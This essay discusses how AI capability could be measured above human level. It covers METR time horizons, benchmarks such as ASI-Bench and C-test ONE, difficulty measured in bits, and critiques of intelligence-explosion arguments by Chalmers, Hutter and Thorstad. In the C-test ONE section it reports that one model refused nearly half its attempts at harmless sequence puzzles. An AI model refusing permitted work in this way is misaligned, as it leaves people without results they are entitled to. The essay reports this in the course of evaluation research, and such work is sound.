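A model with a horizon of a week may still be unable to do a week of somebody's job, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the professionals it compares models with start without an employee's background. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a horizon of a few hours at most, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do. That seems right for office work this year, but it is weak evidence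 about the upper limit of the scale, since the horizons on METR's tasks and on real work are both rising.

The time-horizon scale fails when tasks take longer than a human career, because nobody could finish them and be timed. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year make 80,000 hours, or 2,000 working weeks. From a horizon of one week, that is 11 doublings, which at METR's current pace would take a little over three years. Timing a team wouldn't solve the problem, because METR counts only work that people can't easily divide. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) therefore describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, raises the possibility that the concept breaks down much sooner, at several weeks of work, because most projects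 that long can be divided among people in a way that an hour of debugging can't easily be.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates missing human times from the models' own results, to avoid paying for a new human study with every benchmark. Researchers can check its estimates for ordinary tasks by timing a few people, but they couldn't do this for a task estimated to take a person 500 years. That figure would mean only that models succeed at the task about as often as the trend predicts for a task of that length. The scale would still order tasks by how difficult they are for models, but it would no longer measure human performance.

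### Thresholds far above one person

Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years, using the technology of 2010. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of work, far more than any single career, and the system should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time the experts take. Fixing the date keeps the human baseline from moving as people get better tools and textbooks.

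Nobody can run the human half of this comparison. The nearest substitute is an old problem that a whole field has already failed to solve. By 2010, people had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years. There were never 30,000 of them working on it at once, but their failure is reasonable evidence about what such a group would have achieved in ten years. However, the definition requires a system to win at virtually all tasks, and famous unsolved problems are all tasks that people did badly at.

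Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, on which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing how well people would do alone. In chess, for example, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, but today a human partner adds almost nothing to the best engines. Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside because it could put the bar much higher, and because it could mislead people into thinking that humans would no longer matter, when they would still have to decide which results are worth having. The test also can't measure further improvement, even a thousandfold one, once help from people makes no difference.

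Chojecki's (2025) *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* rates machines on levels that run from fixed scripts to superintelligence. It borrows the idea from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who classified civilisations by how much energy they can use. Energy is measured on a ratio scale with no upper limit, but Chojecki's scale also has a ceiling, because it scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten properties, including planning, memory, generality and economic output. It combines these scores in a weighted geometric mean, which lowers the scores of uneven systems more than an ordinary average would. With equal weights, a machine that scored 1 on nine properties and 0.01 on the tenth would get 0.63 overall, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary average.

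Each property has a lower and an upper anchor. Chojecki suggests the performance of an expert team as one possible upper anchor, and cuts off any score above it. If the lower anchor is 30 points on some test and the expert team gets 80, a machine with 55 points scores 0.5, and a machine with either 80 or 8,000 scores 1. To measure improvement beyond this limit, he adds a self-improvement coefficient, the capability a system gains per unit of resources it spends on its own initiative. This is closer to what people mean by an intelligence explosion. But the coefficient needs a measure that keeps rising as capability does, and if the underlying test scores can't exceed 1, a machine at the top will appear to have stopped improving.

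ASI-Bench, a test published in August 2026, takes its name from artificial superintelligence. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-BENCH*, describe 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, on which more than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours. Each project comes in four versions with the same data and the same scoring, but different amounts of guidance. In one example, the task is to predict how a two-dimensional system will behave. The fullest version supplies the equation and the procedure for solving it, and the barest supplies only the observations and the goal. Eighteen combinations of model and software got these scores out of 100:

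| Guidance | Average | Best unguided system |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| Goal and data, with distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 |

The best unguided system was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, though newer models have come out since. Removing the detailed procedure lowered the average system's score by nearly 22 points, and then removing the name of the method lowered it by only 2.5 more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models have less trouble choosing a method than turning it into a working procedure. That is a useful finding about independence, but it has little to do with superintelligence. Experts prepared a reference solution for every project and wrote the scoring rules around it, so a system that scored 100 would have done without help what the experts already knew how to do.

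### Who could mark the answers

A test can measure more than human performance only if someone can mark answers that no person could have produced. For some problems this is easy. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 times 97 is 8,051, and for numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors is enormously harder than checking them. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so people need to confirm only that the statement at the top is the theorem they wanted. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user gain extra privileges. A tester can confirm such a flaw by exploiting it.

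People can rank answers to other problems without knowing the best possible answer. Anyone can add up the length of a route through 1,000 cities and see that it beats the previous record, even if nobody knows whether a shorter one exists. Route length is a ratio scale, but a route 10 percent shorter isn't evidence of 10 percent more intelligence, since the last 1 percent may be harder to find than all the earlier reductions. People can also rank chess players this way, because a spectator who can't judge a single move can still see who won.

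These problems are also the easiest for developers to train models on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The clearest superhuman results therefore come from the fields where training works best, which makes them a biased sample of what the models can do.

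Some problems are hard both to solve and to check, such as choosing a research direction or judging a philosophical argument. METR included a few in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff design evaluations professionally, so this is fair evidence that today's models fall short. It would be much weaker evidence about a machine that was better at the job than they were, because they might reject a good design without seeing the point of it.

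Tests that reward agreement with experts, such as TASTE, can even rank a machine with worse judgment above one with better judgment. Suppose the experts prefer the better of two proposals 80 percent of the time. A machine with perfect judgment would agree with them on 80 percent of the pairs, while a machine that perfectly predicted the experts' choices, mistakes included, would agree with them on every pair and score higher.

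Experts can judge an answer better when they see the reasons for it. A mathematician can often follow an argument they would never have thought of, and a reader can check a long report one claim at a time. This works as long as each piece is small enough to check and the conclusion follows from the pieces. A hunch about which line of research will yield results in ten years may not divide into such pieces.

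Testers can also wait to see how a machine's decisions turn out. If a machine picks research projects and a laboratory carries them out, the results will eventually show how good the picks were. But the laboratory would also have to fund projects that the machine rejected, or nobody could tell whether the machine had chosen well or most projects would have succeeded that year anyway. And because developers release a new model every few months, they would have replaced the machine long before the results arrived.

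## Whether difficulty can be fixed without reference to people

Whoever makes up the rule for a sequence puzzle knows how the sequence continues, so marking the answers doesn't require a panel of experts. Measuring the puzzle's difficulty is harder. Test publishers usually count how many people get it right, and Epoch AI does much the same with models, but neither method works for a puzzle that nobody has solved yet. Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Hernández-Orallo has been developing a way to calculate difficulty from the rule itself.

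### The C-test of 1998

He wrote the first version, the C-test (C for comprehension), with Neus Minaya-Collado. They had a computer run through the short programs in a minimal language for printing letters, and used the resulting sequences as questions. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) connects the idea with psychologists who define intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. If they are right, the most complex questions need the most intelligence, and a mathematical measure of complexity is enough to build a test.

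The measure they chose is Levin complexity, after the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of *p* in bits + log₂ of the steps *p* takes), over every program *p* that produces x

Suppose two programs both print the right continuation. The first is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, or 2¹⁰, so its total is 20 + 10 = 30. The second is only 12 bits long but takes about a billion steps, or 2³⁰, so its total is 12 + 30 = 42. The Levin complexity is the lower total, 30. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it would be 12, the length of the second program. *Universal Intelligence* argues that time should count because nobody would call a very short program simple if it ran for an enormous time. Counting time also makes the measure computable. A program that has already run for 2³⁰ steps can't have a total below 30, so a search can stop running it.

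The total also shows how long a systematic search for the answer would take. Levin's search runs all possible programs in rounds and gives the shorter ones more steps. In round 30, a 20-bit program gets 2³⁰⁻²⁰ = 1,024 steps, just enough for the first program to finish. By then the search has used roughly 2³⁰ steps. Each additional bit of difficulty doubles the number of steps, so ten more bits multiply it by about a thousand.

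The approach worked reasonably well on people. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that in preliminary experiments, people did worse as the calculated difficulty rose and rarely succeeded from difficulty 8 upwards, and that their results correlated with their IQs. Nobody had used their answers to set the difficulties, so the results could have contradicted the theory. But the small language used to calculate difficulty had no built-in knowledge except the alphabet. A sequence about the months of the year would have needed a program that spelled out all twelve names, so an easy question would have been rated very hard.

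### English as a programming language

The new version, C-test ONE, came out in October 2026. Hernández-Orallo replaced the little language with a language model, so the programs are now instructions in English. For example, the model runs the program "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" by listing the countries.

The length of such a program is measured by how improbable its words are to the model, not by how many letters it has. A word to which the model gives a probability of one half adds one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. The model is given the start of the sequence first, so a hint is shorter by this measure if the visible terms already suggest it. If the model can continue the sequence without a hint, the program is empty and has length zero. Running time is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model generates, including those in its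 reasoning.

One of the questions begins "yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5". The terms are the months spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered, so the next is "enu6". The reference model, the small Qwen3-14B, failed without a hint because it tried to find arithmetic differences between the letters. It also failed with the hint "nth month" but succeeded with "Month names reversed", which it encodes in 39.5 bits given the visible terms. It generated 1,792 tokens with that hint, and adding the base-2 logarithm of that number, 10.8, gives a difficulty of 50.3 bits.

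### From a rule to a question

Another cheap model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, generates the rules. Hernández-Orallo's software gives it a theme, such as chess openings, and specifies how many facts the rule should draw from memory and how many operations it should apply to them. These two numbers roughly follow psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge) and fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something new). Gemini then applies its rule again without access to its first answer. A rule is valid only if it gives the same sequence each time.

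The next requirement deals with the old problem that any finite sequence fits many rules. After "a, b, b, c, c", the rule "nth letter n times" gives another c, but "one a, then each letter twice" gives d. The two rules are about equally long, so the question has no single best answer and the original C-test excluded it. For C-test ONE, Gemini tries to write rival rules that match the visible terms and then diverge, and the software adds some obvious ones, such as repeating the visible terms from the start. Every rival must be longer than the intended rule by a margin, which is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B. The margin is the length of the shortest exception that can be added to a rule. If it were wider, "the odd numbers, except the next one" could count as a serious rival to "the odd numbers", and every question would have a rival of that kind. If a rival falls within the margin, the software shows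 more terms, up to 60, and tries again.

Hernández-Orallo calls questions that pass "unquestionable", but a few of them have another reasonable answer. One starts "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb", and the intended answer goes back to "6 mary". The models reasonably continued the nursery rhyme and were marked wrong. He found three such questions among the 51 he finally used with Qwen3-14B, and the results look slightly better without them.

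Qwen3-14B then has to certify the question by producing up to 20 further terms using a hint or, if no hint works, a full statement of the rule. The simplest description that works sets the difficulty. If none works, the question is dropped from Qwen3-14B's version of the test. Finally, each model taking the test is given only the visible terms and has three attempts to produce the next five, all of which must be correct.

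### Setting a question one can't answer

Neither Gemini nor Qwen3-14B needs to be able to solve the questions, because following a rule is much easier than discovering it, just as multiplying is easier than factoring.

In one of the hardest questions, each term is a snooker colour and a number: "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The fourth number comes from multiplying 4 by the value of the brown ball, also 4, and squaring the result to get 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, adding 4 gives 17, and reversing that gives 71. If the reversed number is even, it is halved. Qwen3-14B could continue this sequence only when it had the whole rule, which took 290 bits, and the difficulty came to 303. None of the twelve models tested, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had made up the rule, got the question right in 36 attempts, though nearly all of them continued the colours.

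The small model does still limit the test, because it has to be able to carry out the rule. Hernández-Orallo repeated the process with two other reference models, and neither could certify anything harder than 190 bits:

| | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions composed | 151 | 151 | 151 |
| Valid | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| Unquestionable | 71 | 80 | 76 |
| Certified | 51 | 38 | 32 |
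| Hardest, in bits | 380 | 187 | 190 |
| Correlation of difficulty with success | −0.79 | −0.72 | −0.53 |

Hernández-Orallo estimates that building another 100 valid questions with this method would take about $140 in Gemini calls and a few days on one modest graphics card.

### How well difficulty predicts success

Under Qwen3-14B, success falls at every step up in difficulty:

| Difficulty in bits | Questions | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
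|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

A model's ability is the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time. For the ten models also on Epoch's index, the ranking by ability correlates with Epoch's ranking at +0.76. This is good evidence that the calculated difficulties are meaningful, since they were calculated without any model's score.

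The result is weaker evidence for Levin complexity in particular, because leaving out the running time only moves the correlation with success from −0.79 to −0.78. Even the number of characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it correlates at −0.68. Hernández-Orallo replies that character counts do much worse with the other reference models, for example −0.36 against −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning. He also expects running time to matter more once models reason for billions of tokens. Both replies are fair, but so far the results mainly support measuring how improbable a description is.

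A short rule can also be practically impossible to find. "The first byte of a standard hash of n" takes one line to state, but its output looks random, so a model that relies on clues in the terms couldn't find it. No such question got through, because the small reference models can't calculate a hash unaided. Hernández-Orallo suggests flagging short rules that the visible terms don't make any easier to find. He doesn't want to remove questions merely because no model can solve them, since difficulty would then once again depend on who takes the test.

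### The ten hardest questions

The most ambitious claim is that the scale has room to measure models much stronger than today's. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, the fitted success rate falls below one third at 190 bits, and the scale continues to 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these two points the supra-intelligence window.

The window contains only ten questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered them correctly on 27 percent of its attempts and solved two of the ten on most attempts. Hernández-Orallo points out that with so few questions, its true success rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. Two of the ten are also probably easier than their difficulty scores suggest, because their descriptions spell out lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest models usually solved them. A score is too high whenever the search misses a hint that would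 have lowered it.

Refusals are a bigger problem. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 100 of its 213 attempts at the 71 unquestionable questions, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the cryptic sequences as attempts to trick it. Hernández-Orallo let another Anthropic-recommended model answer the refused questions, and that model gave about two fifths of the answers credited to Fable. Without this substitution, Anthropic's models refused at least once on eight of the ten hardest questions. Excluding the remaining non-answers doesn't change the overall correlation, but it also doesn't show how Fable would have done at the top of the scale. The twelve models also didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

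### Kelvin and rankine

Hernández-Orallo claims that the bits form a ratio scale, because they have equal steps and a true zero, the point at which no search is needed. On this scale, a 100-bit question is twice as difficult as a 50-bit one, but doubling the bits squares the number of search steps, from 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰).

In an appendix he checks this by comparing the three reference models. Kelvin and rankine both start at absolute zero, so a temperature in one is always the same multiple of the temperature in the other, which isn't true of Celsius and Fahrenheit. If bits are like kelvin, abilities measured with one reference model should be a fixed multiple of those measured with another. They nearly are. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and the lines fitted to the results miss zero by at most 7 bits, which is within the margin of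 error. Two very weak models, with abilities near zero under all three reference models, help keep the lines close to zero. The lines still fit without them, but with wider margins of error.

Hernández-Orallo presents this only as a check that a ratio scale is possible, and it can't establish more than that. Squared bits would pass the same check, because if one set of abilities is 1.46 times another, the squares of the first are 1.46² times the squares of the second. On the squared scale, a model with twice the bits would have four times the ability. The reason to prefer plain bits comes from the theory of search, which gives the time a blind search would take but not the ability needed to avoid one.

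Models do avoid blind search. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. That would allow only 3.3 more bits of blind search each year, so getting from 190 bits to 380 would take 57 years. But Google's Gemini Flash-Lite gained roughly 25 bits between versions 3.1 and 3.5, both released in 2026. The newer model can't have searched 2²⁵, or about 33 million, times as long, so its search must be much better directed.

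### Whose bits they are

These difficulties are calculated without human scores, but they depend on models trained on a great deal of human writing. The question about reversed months has a difficulty of 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning, because only Qwen3-14B could continue it from a three-word hint. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) had already conceded that difficulty depends on the machine used to measure it, which is also the main problem with the universal intelligence score.

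Hernández-Orallo answers that a language model is a sensible choice of machine because it represents human culture, which makes the difficulties measured with it meaningful to people. The three reference models also give almost identical rankings of the twelve test-takers, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. This agreement resolves the worry about contrived machines, at least below 190 bits. But the scale still depends on people, since all three models learned from human text. The US states in order of admission take 36 bits because people write about such things, whereas a civilisation that had never heard of the United States would see fifty arbitrary names.

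He accepts that the questions are in English and mostly draw on Western culture, and says that others can use the same method with models of other languages. Each version would still start from some culture's knowledge, so the method's definition of difficulty depends on human knowledge even though it no longer depends on human performance.

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, also try to remove knowledge from the test. They gave models 100 short sequences of ones and zeros and asked for a formula that reproduces each. A formula that captured a real pattern could earn full marks, one that only listed the positions of the ones could earn a tenth, and one that just printed the sequence could earn a hundredth. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, with every sequence wrong. The researchers' own method scores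 1 by design. They conclude that newer models can get worse at basic reasoning while improving on tests built around people.

This is hard to believe, because GPT-4o mini reproduced every sequence by printing it, and a model as capable as GPT-5.2 can surely copy a row of digits. A zero more likely reflects how the model interpreted the request. Printing is also the right answer for a short sequence without a pattern, because no shorter description exists. Hernández-Orallo adds that SuperARC does not rule out other ways to continue a sequence. The models did much better when Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The researchers attributed this to memorised formulas and kept to ones and zeros, but Hernández-Orallo thinks a test should measure such knowledge too.

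### Sequences and everything else

C-test ONE is two months old, and nobody else seems to have published a replication or a criticism yet. The most obvious objection is that it contains only sequences. Hernández-Orallo defends this by arguing that finding a hidden rule is an inverse problem, which means working back from observations to what produced them. He quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who noted that geologists, oil companies and astronomers all face such problems.

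But a geologist also has to decide where to drill, and there may be nothing to find. A sequence puzzle always has a rule, and the solver cannot gather new evidence. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* reports the same criticism of the original C-test, that its questions are passive. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a next step, with difficulty calculated from the solution to the game, but nobody has yet shown that the method works for games.

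Practice could also spoil the test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, describe a program based on the observation that most IQ questions come in a few formats, such as filling in a missing number. C-test ONE has only one format, and its code is public, so a developer could generate as many practice questions as they wanted. A model trained on these could become unusually good at continuing sequences, even if the test itself used fresh questions to prevent it from memorising the answers.

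A model can also be much better at sequences than at other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol came first of the twelve on C-test ONE but did about as well as guessing on the research proposals in TASTE.

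## What "explosion" claims when the scale can be stretched

Hernández-Orallo's bits may be a ratio scale for the difficulty of sequence puzzles, but nobody has one for intelligence as a whole. "Explosion" describes the shape of a curve, and if we know only that each machine is more intelligent than the last, we can draw that curve in almost any shape.

### The same machines on three scales

Suppose that each of five machines designs the next, and that they score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some measure of intelligence. Someone who prefers a different scale can replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, which is the number of doublings needed to reach it from 1, or with 1 minus 1/score.

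| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Logarithm of the score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 − 1/score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |

The scores grow exponentially, their logarithms grow linearly, and the numbers in the last row flatten out below 1. All three rows describe the same machines and rank them in the same order.

Weight doesn't have this problem. Two one-kilogram bags on one side of a balance match a two-kilogram bag on the other, so a scale on which the big bag weighed three times as much as a small one would give wrong totals. Two people of average ability don't add up to a genius, so we have no similar way to find out which of the three rows is right.

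Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. That would exclude a scale on which people are barely ahead of mice, but intuition doesn't seem precise enough to choose between the first two rows of the table, especially for machines unlike anything we have met. Chalmers gives a better answer in his 2012 reply to his critics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that any measure people devise will be centred on humans, and Chalmers replied that it would at least capture something people care about.

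Hutter describes a case where rescaling creates an explosion instead of removing one. Perfect chess play counts as an intelligence of 1, and at every time t before 1, the best program has an intelligence of t. The programs approach perfect play without an explosion. But on the scale 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, a program at 0.9 gets 10 and one at 0.999 gets 1,000, and the curve goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The same formula turns the last row of the table back into the first. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one at t.

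He is also relying on intuition, and the stretched scale is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose I is the share of moves a program gets right. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of moves per mistake. If a game takes 40 moves, a program at 0.99 makes a mistake every two or three games, and one at 0.999 makes a mistake about once in 25 games. Their opponents would notice the difference. Similarly, passengers in a driverless car care how far it goes between crashes, and may not care that the share of safe miles rose by less than a tenth of a percent. Both scales are useful, and the word "intelligence" doesn't determine which to use.

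### Two years, one year, six months

A speed explosion is easier to state, because calculations per second can be counted and have a true zero. In the standard example, which Chalmers traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, the designers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. The first doubling takes two years, so the total never passes four years. After t years, the computers are 4/(4 − t) times as fast as at the start, which is twice as fast after two years, four times after three and eight times after three and a half. This is the same runaway curve as in Hutter's chess case, with four years as the unit of time, but here it arises without stretching the scale.

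Taken literally, the series requires the thirtieth doubling to take about a tenth of a second, and no factory can make chips that quickly. If building each new generation of chips always took three months, speed could double at most four times a year, however fast the designers thought. Speed could still rise sixteenfold every year, but it would never become infinite.

Whether this counts as an explosion of intelligence depends partly on how we define "intelligence". Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its methods were no better than ours. He suggests separating gains in speed from gains in method as well as we can, then stipulating which of them "intelligence" covers. That seems sensible, since the being could do the same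 things under either definition.

### Ten percent, then five percent

For intelligence itself, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing others. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that designed the first. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only up to that point.

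His main worry is diminishing returns. If gains start at 10 percent and halve each generation, the total levels off about 21 percent above the start. But shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If the nth gain is 10/n percent, giving 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, the total grows without limit, though it takes about 620 generations to double. Both series begin with 10 and 5, so the first two generations wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

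The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected in 2012 that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument rules this out by definition, because each machine must exceed the last by at least some fixed amount, which he calls δ (delta). That is correct, but the definition leaves open whether real machines could keep improving by δ. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue, and says he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it.

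Changing the scale can remove the ceiling on the machines with halving gains, but it can't change which other machines they beat. On the original scale, the starting point is 1 and the ceiling is 1.2137. If we convert each original score I to 1/(1.2137 − I), the scores of these machines grow without limit. But suppose a rival company has a machine that is 30 percent above the starting point on the original scale. The machines with halving gains never overtake it, whatever numbers we give them, whereas machines that gain 10 percent every time overtake it in the third generation.

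### An explosion "without intelligence"

In a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", Chalmers also tries to avoid measuring intelligence. He replaces intelligence with two narrower capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that any increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to build systems with G. H is another capacity we care about that correlates with G. For example, G could be programming ability and H scientific reasoning. Better programmers might write programs that are even better at programming, and those programs might also be better at science.

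The formal version of the argument in Chalmers uses these definitions:

- G(x) is a positive number that gives the level of G in system x.
- G′(x) is the highest level of G that x is capable of giving to a system it creates.
- G is self-amplifying, relative to us, if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G among the systems that follow from us. In symbols, G′(us) > G(us), and G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b).
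- G "loosely tracks" H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H.

The argument's two premises are that G is self-amplifying relative to us and that G loosely tracks H among the systems that follow from us. Chalmers concludes that both G and H will rise far above human levels unless something stops the machines from using their abilities.

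Suppose people's programming ability is 100 and the best program they can write has an ability of 120. That program is 1.2 times as good a programmer as they are, so by the first premise it can write one at least 1.2 times as good as the program they wrote, or 144. If each program writes the next, programming ability after n generations is at least 100 × 1.2ⁿ, so it has grown more than a hundredfold by the 26th generation. By the second premise, scientific reasoning must eventually pass any level we name. If a hundredfold increase in scientific reasoning takes a thousandfold increase in programming ability, it will arrive by the 38th generation.

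However, the second premise doesn't specify how fast H rises. If scientific reasoning gains ten points whenever programming ability rises tenfold, it will eventually pass every level, but it will gain only about ten points every 13 generations. On those scales, programming ability explodes while scientific reasoning improves steadily. Chalmers writes that H will explode along with G, but the formal argument establishes only that H has no ceiling.

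Chalmers also shows how to weaken the premises. They have to hold for only one type of machine, and G doesn't have to correlate with H itself, only with the ability to create systems that have H. A superb programmer that was hopeless at science might still write a program that was good at it. He gives the example of happiness. Being good at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might help the system create happy ones.

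### What the argument still assumes

The argument doesn't use the word "intelligence", but it still depends on the choice of scale, because its definition of self-amplifying compares ratios. For example, we could assign levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the machines whose gains fell from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5. On this new scale, each machine builds one with twice its own level, so the capacity is self-amplifying and rises without limit. Yet none of the machines ever gets more than about 21 percent above the starting level on the old scale.

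The second premise prevents this trick from proving anything interesting. If only a machine 30 percent above the start can solve a certain scientific problem, no machine in the series will solve it, however we relabel the machines. The premise depends on which levels machines pass, not on ratios. The choice of H therefore matters a lot, and H should be something we can identify without a scale of intelligence, such as the ability to solve particular problems.

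People who think intelligence is many abilities can also raise the same objection about a single ability, such as programming. Programming includes finding bugs, choosing a design and working out what the user wants, and one system may be better than another at the first but worse at the last. Somebody has to weight these skills before programming ability can be measured by a single number.

It is also unclear whether programming and scientific ability would improve together. The best models now write most of the code at leading laboratories, but on TASTE some of the strongest did about as well as guessing at choosing between research proposals. Chalmers calls the correlation between capacities a substantive open question, and that still seems right.

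Even if both capacities are measurable, the first premise still needs support. In the 2012 reply, Chalmers mentions a teacher at a talk in Berkeley who suggested a parallel to Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10 percent better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and a human brain can absorb only so much. Machines that design other machines may not face the same limits, but showing this would take evidence about machines, which the form of the argument doesn't provide.

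### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-developed criticism of the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but denies that there is good evidence for the growth that is supposed to follow.

He points out that "accelerating" has two meanings. A rise from 1 to 2 and then to 4 is accelerating if we count the points gained, but steady if we count the percentage gained. Exponential growth can also be slow, since a quantity growing 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date, like the speed series. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold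 in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Forecasters have mistakenly assumed before that a period of very fast growth would continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. That year is nearly over, and there are a little over eight billion people. The scale didn't cause the error, because population is easy to count.

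Thorstad expects the growth of machine intelligence to slow partly because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold.

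Harder ideas would have delayed the speed explosion by only about eight months if the researchers had been programs running on the chips and nothing except research had been needed. An eighteenfold increase over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, the next would have taken only 57 percent as long. The doublings would then have taken two years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years instead of four.

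In reality, chips also need mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad's stronger argument is that such bottlenecks limit how much the whole process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can become as fast as we like but the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He adds that the laws of physics set limits, since the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

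A tenfold limit would rule out infinite growth but still allow very fast growth. If a doubling takes two years now, a process ten times faster would double every 2.4 months and grow a thousandfold in two years. To prevent that, the bottlenecks would have to be tighter or get worse as the machines improved. They might, since the cost of a new chip factory has already risen into the billions of dollars.

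Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. He doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

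Thorstad's doubt about the 33 million is reasonable, but whether progress looks like a straight line depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises in a straight line, those odds rise exponentially. Thorstad can accurately describe the progress of chess programs as slow, and an enthusiast can accurately describe the same progress as an explosion. He challenges advocates to find a measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, though a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans isn't always an equal step in difficulty.

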